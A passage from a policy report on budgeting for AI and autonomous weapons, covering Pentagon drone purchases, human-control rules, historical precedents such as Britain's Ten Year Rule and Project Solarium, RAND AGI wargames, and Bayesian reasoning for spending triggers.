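Buying more slowly would at least give officials time to update the rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. At a hearing in May 2026, Republican Senator Joni Ernst said the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous weapons faster than the directive's drafters had expected. Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Michael agreed the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran, and that he expected it to change more often in future.

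Private companies lead the development of AI and drones, whereas the government funded and controlled the Manhattan Project. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, thought Congress should set the limits on these technologies rather than leave that to the companies.

A Senate panel has since approved some limits on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selects targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

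The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress accepted the cut and gave the drone group only the House's $1 billion, the office's funding per dollar of drone group spending would fall by about 92 percent. The comparison is rough because the office tests all kinds of weapons, and the cut does not prove that anyone has skipped a test. But more weapons and stricter rules both increase the need for testing. An untested weapon may fail in war, and it may not deter a rival who suspects that it would fail.

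### The Iran war and the cost of using AI

New weapons also create running costs. The armed forces pay for fuel, repairs and training from the same operating accounts that fund much of their AI software.

Lackey's claim that the Iran war has drained these accounts has some independent support. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, on "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created". Rogers wanted any reconciliation bill cut down to fill that hole. His remark confirms that money is short, but not that commands have cut AI software.

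The structure of operating budgets makes such cuts likely. Suppose a command has $100 million a year, of which $70 million goes on fuel, repairs and other costs it can't easily reduce. If a war adds $15 million to those costs, the money left for everything else, including software and training, falls by half, from $30 million to $15 million. The command could cancel a software subscription within months, but it has to keep paying for parts to keep its aircraft flying.

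Temporary funding adds to the problem. Under the stopgap law, commands have to cover further war costs from budgets held at roughly the 2026 level unless Congress votes extra money. The Senate Appropriations Committee notes that stopgap laws do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation. A one-time grant can therefore buy drones but leave the armed forces without money to operate them. A ministry could avoid this by approving a weapon only when budgets for the following years include its software, repairs and training.

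### Equipment without trained units

The Senate committee found that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the law's defence funds. The law provided about $150 billion for defence, so roughly $75 billion was left. This weakens the argument that the department needed another $350 billion in one year, although slow spending does not by itself mean waste, because Congress gave the department until 2029 to obligate the money.

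The Pentagon's accounts also make it hard to tell how much equipment is in use. The department has just failed its ninth audit, and officials hope to pass one in 2028. Until then, Congress needs simpler evidence, such as how many drones each unit has flown in exercises and how many remain in storage.

Training also seems to be behind. The Senate committee criticises the armed forces for being slow to apply the lessons of recent wars to their training and doctrine. On September 30 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command would combine buying and operations but would not exist for about a year.

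The command's future is uncertain. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that its start-up money was also supposed to come from reconciliation. A December 3 memo sets milestones for establishing the command by October 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that its support in Congress is shaky. Even on schedule, the command would be ready only as fiscal 2027, the year of the $54.6 billion request, ended on September 30. Existing units could use some of the drones before then, but the new command could have little influence over which ones the Pentagon bought.

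Suppose a ministry can afford 100,000 drones but can train crews to use only 20,000 a year. If it buys them all at once and stored drones lose 30 percent of their military value each year, the drones will have lost almost half their combined value by the time crews can use them. Buying 20,000 a year avoids most of that loss and lets the ministry change the design as it learns. Hegseth similarly said that the lesson of Ukraine was the ability to adapt, not any one type of drone.

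The case for a larger drone order is that manufacturers won't expand their factories for small ones. A ministry can instead pay for the extra capacity directly, or sign a multi-year contract that lets it change the design of each batch. It can then order more drones as soon as more crews are ready.

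## Revising the plan as threats and technology change

A ministry that buys drones in yearly batches can change the next batch, but someone has to decide to do so. The forecasts behind its first AI budget may also shift by several years before the money runs out. To keep up, the ministry needs reviews on fixed dates, triggers for revising the plan that officials agree on in advance, a team paid to argue against current policy, and money that can move between budgets.

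The main review should come before the ministry writes its budget request, while the findings can still change it. An annual review is probably enough for spending on staff and buildings. For spending that depends on what the newest models can do, a short quarterly check would cut the average wait between an event and a decision from six months to six weeks.

The ministry needs a reserve that will last until the legislature can vote for more money. If a vote takes six months, and the most expensive measure the ministry might have to start immediately costs $200 million a year, the reserve should be $100 million. The ministry may spend it only after a trigger, which is an observable event, named in advance, that starts a set change in spending. The legislature should let the reserve carry over from year to year, because otherwise officials will find reasons to spend it before each fiscal year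 ends.

### The Ten Year Rule

Britain's yearly review between the world wars did not work. On August 15, 1919, the War Cabinet told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. In Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1924 vol 169 cc1304-5* (1924), the prime minister explains that the forces still had to provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency.

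The original rule had an end date that the forces could plan for. *UK Defence News, 1920-1938* (Crafts, 2012) describes how the Air Force and Navy argued in 1923 that they should be fully ready for a major war by 1929. The government approved 52 air squadrons and 30 cruisers, but the next government scaled the programmes back.

In 1928 Winston Churchill, who then ran the Treasury, got the Cabinet to make the rule renew automatically. The Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928) required the forces to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years." The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on military planning, was to review the assumption every year by June, and its secretary had to remind the prime minister. Any department that thought circumstances had changed had to ask for an earlier review.

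The rule did not specify what would count as a change, which weakened these safeguards. If a review ended without a decision, the assumption moved forward another year. If a major war ever comes, a rolling assumption of ten years without one will also have become false ten years earlier. Britain went to war in September 1939, so the rule was correct when the Cabinet renewed it in 1928 but wrong from September 1929, more than two years before the Cabinet dropped it.

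The rule harmed budgets less than is often thought. Most of the cuts came before 1923, and by Crafts's figures, planned spending rose from £108 million in 1928 to £115 million in 1932 at constant prices. The greater harm was to planning. *Between the Wars*, from the official history of Britain's war economy, says that in 1928 the officials responsible for military supplies asked whether to expect mountains or plains, and a hot climate or a cold one, but the Committee of Imperial Defence could not tell them. For years its work amounted to "leisurely essay-writing" about what a great war might require.

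Cancelling the rule did not produce a new plan either. A Cabinet committee recommended cancellation in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and attacked Shanghai. The committee that would list the forces' worst deficiencies did not meet until November 1933, according to The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935). The deficiencies committee asked for £77 million over five years, and in July 1934 the Cabinet agreed to £57 million. By March 1935, three years after the recommendation to cancel the rule, yearly defence spending had risen only 11 percent. In the meantime, the air minister had warned that training crews, buying land and building airfields would take years.

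A ministry that assumes no AI system can run a major cyberattack unaided before 2029 should keep that date fixed, so that the time it can rely on shrinks by a year at each annual review. The assumption should lapse unless ministers renew it in writing, with reasons. They also need a replacement budget ready for when it lapses.

### Project Solarium

Reviews are of little use if all the participants already agree. In 1953 President Eisenhower dealt with this by making officials compete in Project Solarium, the review that preceded the New Look. He conceived it with Dulles, his secretary of state.

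*Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025), a guide from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes how the exercise worked. A panel of experts first wrote precise instructions for three strategies towards the Soviet Union. Three teams of seven then each made the strongest possible case for one of them. The first team, under the diplomat George Kennan, argued for containing Soviet expansion without direct confrontation. The second argued for drawing a line that the Soviet Union could cross only at the risk of war, and the third argued for pushing back Soviet control in places such as Eastern Europe.

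All three teams started from the same documents but worked separately for six weeks in the basement of the National War College. Their instructions covered troops, money, casualties, timetables and the likely reactions of allies and Congress. They presented their cases to Eisenhower on July 16. He spent only about two days on the project, one at the start and one at the end.

The exercise was cheap. It took 21 people six weeks, or about two and a half person-years, which would cost less than $800,000 today at $300,000 per person per year.

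It is less clear how much the exercise achieved. Hudson (2023) finds in *Solarium at 70* that Eisenhower's administration hardly mentioned it again and that no president made it a standard procedure. Most of the documents stayed secret for more than 30 years. The exercise's reputation grew after their release in the 1980s, when historians were already revising their low opinion of Eisenhower. A 1956 *Fortune* article described the resulting policy as a blend of the first two teams' findings. That is hard to reconcile with the Oxford guide's argument that the method keeps a strategy from becoming a diluted mix. The guide's suggestion that Solarium "arguably helped prevent nuclear war" also goes well beyond the evidence.

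The evidence for a more modest benefit is stronger. Participants recalled that the exercise taught senior advisers the arguments and left them in no doubt about what the president had decided. Kennan thought it was most useful for making officials take a fresh look at what they had been doing.

Smith and colleagues leave open whether the method suits problems where the government controls fewer of the levers, who should sponsor the work, and how secret it should be. AI raises all of these difficulties, since private firms control most of the technology and employ many of the people who understand it. A ministry could still give three teams the same forecasts and have one argue for sprinting, one for planning for the long term, and one for waiting. It should also make each team state what evidence would change its mind.

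Solarium was a one-time exercise, but AI forecasts can shift within months. Between large exercises, a ministry could keep four or five people who have full access to secret evidence and can speak directly to the minister. They should move to other jobs after two years or so, because people who depend on a department for promotion tend to stop contradicting it.

### Eisenhower after Sputnik

In April 1957 Eisenhower appointed the Gaither Committee to study a $40 billion plan for shelters against nuclear attack. The committee went far beyond its instructions. Its report reached the National Security Council on November 7, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and soon leaked to the press.

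According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, the committee wanted to add $3 billion to $5 billion a year to defence spending for five years, not counting fallout shelters. It would have raised the first order of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. Eisenhower conceded about $2 billion.

Other figures make Eisenhower look less restrained. In his *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union* (1958), he asked for an extra $1.3 billion immediately and planned to spend about $4 billion more in 1959 than in 1957. The $4 billion covers two years of growth and includes education, science and military pay, so it doesn't measure how much extra spending the panel secured. But Time reported that the administration had dropped its $38 billion ceiling on defence spending and that the Pentagon was working with a figure of $42 billion for 1959.

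Eisenhower had good reasons to resist the rest. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union since 1956, and he knew from the pictures that it was still testing its long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. The first American missiles used liquid fuel, which crews had to load just before launch, and he didn't want to buy hundreds of them when solid-fuel missiles would soon make them obsolete. The historian David Snead adds that the panel never assessed how likely the Soviet Union was to attack.

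Many of those who wanted more spending had something to gain. Senators Lyndon Johnson and Stuart Symington were leading candidates for the next Democratic presidential nomination. Defence companies and scientists saw a chance to get more government money. Another historian, Yanek Mieczkowski, argues that most Americans did not panic and that politicians and the press created the crisis.

Eisenhower could not use his best evidence in public without exposing the U-2 flights. His approval rating fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, partly for other reasons, and claims of a "missile gap" outlasted his presidency. A ministry that expects to rely on secret evidence should arrange beforehand for a few opposition legislators to see it. It should also be careful about copying his restraint, which was justified because he had the U-2 photographs and would otherwise have been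 a gamble.

His 1959 budget also included a contingency fund for "possible new technological discoveries." An AI ministry could copy the fund more safely, since it let the government respond to a surprise without having to predict it.

### A $200 billion claim

RAND has tested how officials might react to a similar shock over AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants play senior advisers to the American president. Intelligence agencies tell them that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have passed a threshold that represents AGI and wants direct government support.

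Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct Chinese progress, while those who worried more about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The more strongly participants believed that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, the more aggressively they responded, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

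The participants had to judge whether 12 months was realistic and whether the company's system was really AGI, but none of them had a good way to check these claims. They wanted a government team that could quickly assess how long a first mover's advantage would last. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, also lists credible technical verification among the common needs. By the time he wrote, the group had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios. Each exercise lasts two hours, so they are better evidence of officials' first responses than of what a government would do after a month of debate.

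Analysts could begin some of the checking with public facts. A programme that had to finish in 12 months would have little time to build new computing centres, so it would depend mostly on centres that already existed or were nearly complete. Analysts could look for existing customers losing access to those centres, large transfers of chips, and researchers leaving other projects. If they found none of these, the announced programme might still be real, but it probably would not be working to a 12-month deadline.

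Evidence about a rival's budget does not reveal some other dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten later exercises, with 119 participants, that centred on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. A ministry that watched only for national AGI programmes would miss that threat.

### What one alarm justifies

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a dangerous AI programme. Its warning system detects 70 percent of real programmes but also sounds in 20 percent of cases where there is none. In 100 such situations, 10 programmes would be real and the system would catch seven. It would also sound falsely in 18 of the other 90. Only seven of the 25 alarms would be genuine:

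chance after an alarm = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 28 percent

If the system stays silent, the chance falls to 4 percent, because three of the 75 silent cases would hide a real programme.

To decide what to do when the threat has a 28 percent chance of being real, the ministry can divide the cost of each measure by the damage it would prevent if the threat were real. A measure is worth its cost if the chance that the threat is real is higher than the result. The sums in this table are invented.

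| Measure | Cost | Damage prevented if the threat is real | Worth it above | Before any alarm (10%) | After an alarm (28%) | After silence (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a core testing team | $30m | $1bn | 3% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gather more intelligence on the rival | $60m | $1bn | 6% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reserve chips and grid connections | $200m | $1bn | 20% | No | Yes | No |
| Start an emergency build-up | $10bn | $20bn | 50% | No | No | No |

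The alarm changes only the decision about whether to reserve chips and grid connections. The emergency build-up would cost $10 billion and prevent $5.6 billion of damage on average.

A second alarm from an independent source with the same accuracy would raise the chance to 58 percent and justify the build-up. If both sources had relied on the same informant, the chance would still be close to 28 percent.

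The ministry could also improve the warning system. If the system caught every real programme but still gave a false alarm 20 percent of the time when there was none, an alarm would raise the chance of a real programme to only 36 percent. If it still missed 30 percent of real programmes but cut the false alarm rate to 5 percent, an alarm would raise that chance to 61 percent. Catching every programme matters more for avoiding surprise, but for deciding whether to spend $10 billion, the ministry should pay analysts to rule out innocent explanations.

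Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. A system that checks every quarter, with a 20 percent chance of a false alarm each time, has a 59 percent chance of at least one in a year with no threat. Requiring two independent alarms in the same quarter lowers this to 15 percent, but the system would then catch only about half of real programmes in any one quarter. One alarm should therefore be enough to start cheap measures that take a long time, while expensive ones should wait for two.

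The starting estimate matters as much as the alarm. After the same alarm, an adviser who began at 20 percent should move to 47 percent, and one who began at 50 percent should move to 78 percent. The two would disagree about the emergency build-up even if they agreed about the new evidence. The ministry should therefore record everyone's estimate before an alarm comes.

### Triggers for raising and lowering spending

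A useful trigger specifies the event, who confirms it, how spending will change and by when. The thresholds below are examples that a ministry would have to adjust.

| Kind of spending | Raise it when | Lower it when |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Government testers confirm that a model can run a week-long cyber operation without human help. Add 25% to the testing budget within 60 days. | A levy on developers has paid for independent tests for two years, and state testers find the tests sound. Cut public testing by the amount the levy covers. |
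| Capability spending | Approved government work has waited more than three months for computing power in two successive quarters. Release the next payment for a cluster. | State-owned clusters have stood idle more than 40% of the time for a year. Cancel the next chip order and rent instead. |
| Defence applications | Two independent sources confirm that a rival has fielded a system that beats a current defence. Order the next batch of countermeasures. | Units have stored more than a year's supply of drones that their crews cannot yet operate. Stop buying until training catches up. |

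Some of these triggers would reward the people who report them. Testers who find a dangerous ability would get a larger budget, so a second team outside the ministry should repeat the test. The armed forces have a similar interest in reporting that a rival has beaten their defences.

Rivals may also respond to the triggers. If a government announced that it would match any programme above $100 billion, a rival could keep its programme at $99 billion, or announce a false one to make the government waste money. Triggers for safety spending can probably be public, since a rival gains little from manipulating them. Triggers for defence spending should stay secret from everyone except the legislators who oversee them.

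A quarter without warnings is weak grounds for cutting spending. In the warning example, a second quiet quarter would reduce the chance of a hidden programme from 4 percent to about 1.5 percent if the two checks were independent. They probably aren't, because a rival that can hide a programme from one check can probably hide it from the next. A ministry should also set the threshold for cutting spending well below the one for raising it, especially for staff. If it dismissed testers whenever the estimate fell below 10 percent and rehired them whenever it rose above that, it would spend much of its money on recruitment and rarely have an experienced team.

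### Why programmes outlive their reasons

Cutting a programme is usually harder than starting one, because the savings are spread across many people while the losses fall on a few. If a government with 50 million taxpayers ends a programme that costs $200 million a year and employs 1,000 people in one town, each taxpayer saves $4 a year, which few will write to their representatives about. The workers lose their jobs, the town loses its largest employer, and the contractor loses a customer worth paying lobbyists to keep.

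Eisenhower complained about this in his 1958 *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union*. He told Congress that it was no good demanding sacrifice one day and, "for local reasons," opposing the closure of an unneeded federal facility the next. *Time* had reported that the administration meant to trim spending on rivers and harbours, but that Eisenhower would leave Congress responsible for cutting its members' favourite projects.

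A committee report during the financial crisis of 1931 led Britain to plan cuts of £3.5 million to the army's budget, but by 1933 the army was planning to spend only £0.6 million less than in 1931. A decade earlier, however, Britain had cut defence spending from £189.5 million to £111 million in a single year, a fall of about 30 percent after adjusting for falling prices. By then the First World War was over, the public finances were weak, and a committee of businessmen from outside the armed forces had proposed the cuts. Governments may be able to make large cuts when the reason for a programme has clearly gone and someone with no stake in it reviews the spending, but an AI threat may never end so clearly.

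Contracts with cancellation fees make a plan harder to revise. Suppose a ministry signs for an entire $1 billion computing centre and owes a 30 percent fee on any work it cancels. After spending $300 million on land, power and the building, it learns that agencies do not need the chips. Cancelling the remaining $700 million of work costs $210 million, and officials will be tempted to finish the centre so that they have something to show for the money.

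With staged commitments, the ministry would first commit to the site and building, then decide separately whether to buy the chips. It could stop after spending $300 million and owe nothing more. Suppliers may charge extra for this option. If staging adds $50 million to the cost whether or not the ministry finishes the centre, staging is worthwhile if the chance of cancelling is above about 24 percent. The chance would easily exceed that for a large cluster whose users have not yet appeared, but not for a routine order of office computers.

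A programme with an expiry date ends unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, so its opponents no longer have to win a vote to stop it. The date alone is not enough, since Britain reviewed the Ten Year Rule every year and still kept it too long. Supporters should have to show that the original reason for the programme still holds, using the measures that the ministry chose at the start. The ministry could also set aside money to retrain workers or help the town find another use for the site, so that fewer people have a reason to fight the closure.

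Expiry dates can drive away the people a ministry most needs, because experienced testers will start looking for other jobs well before a programme ends. Safety research may also take longer than a single budget cycle to produce results. A two-year limit suits chip purchases and rented computing, but testing teams could have a five-year term, with the decision on renewal due two years before it ends.
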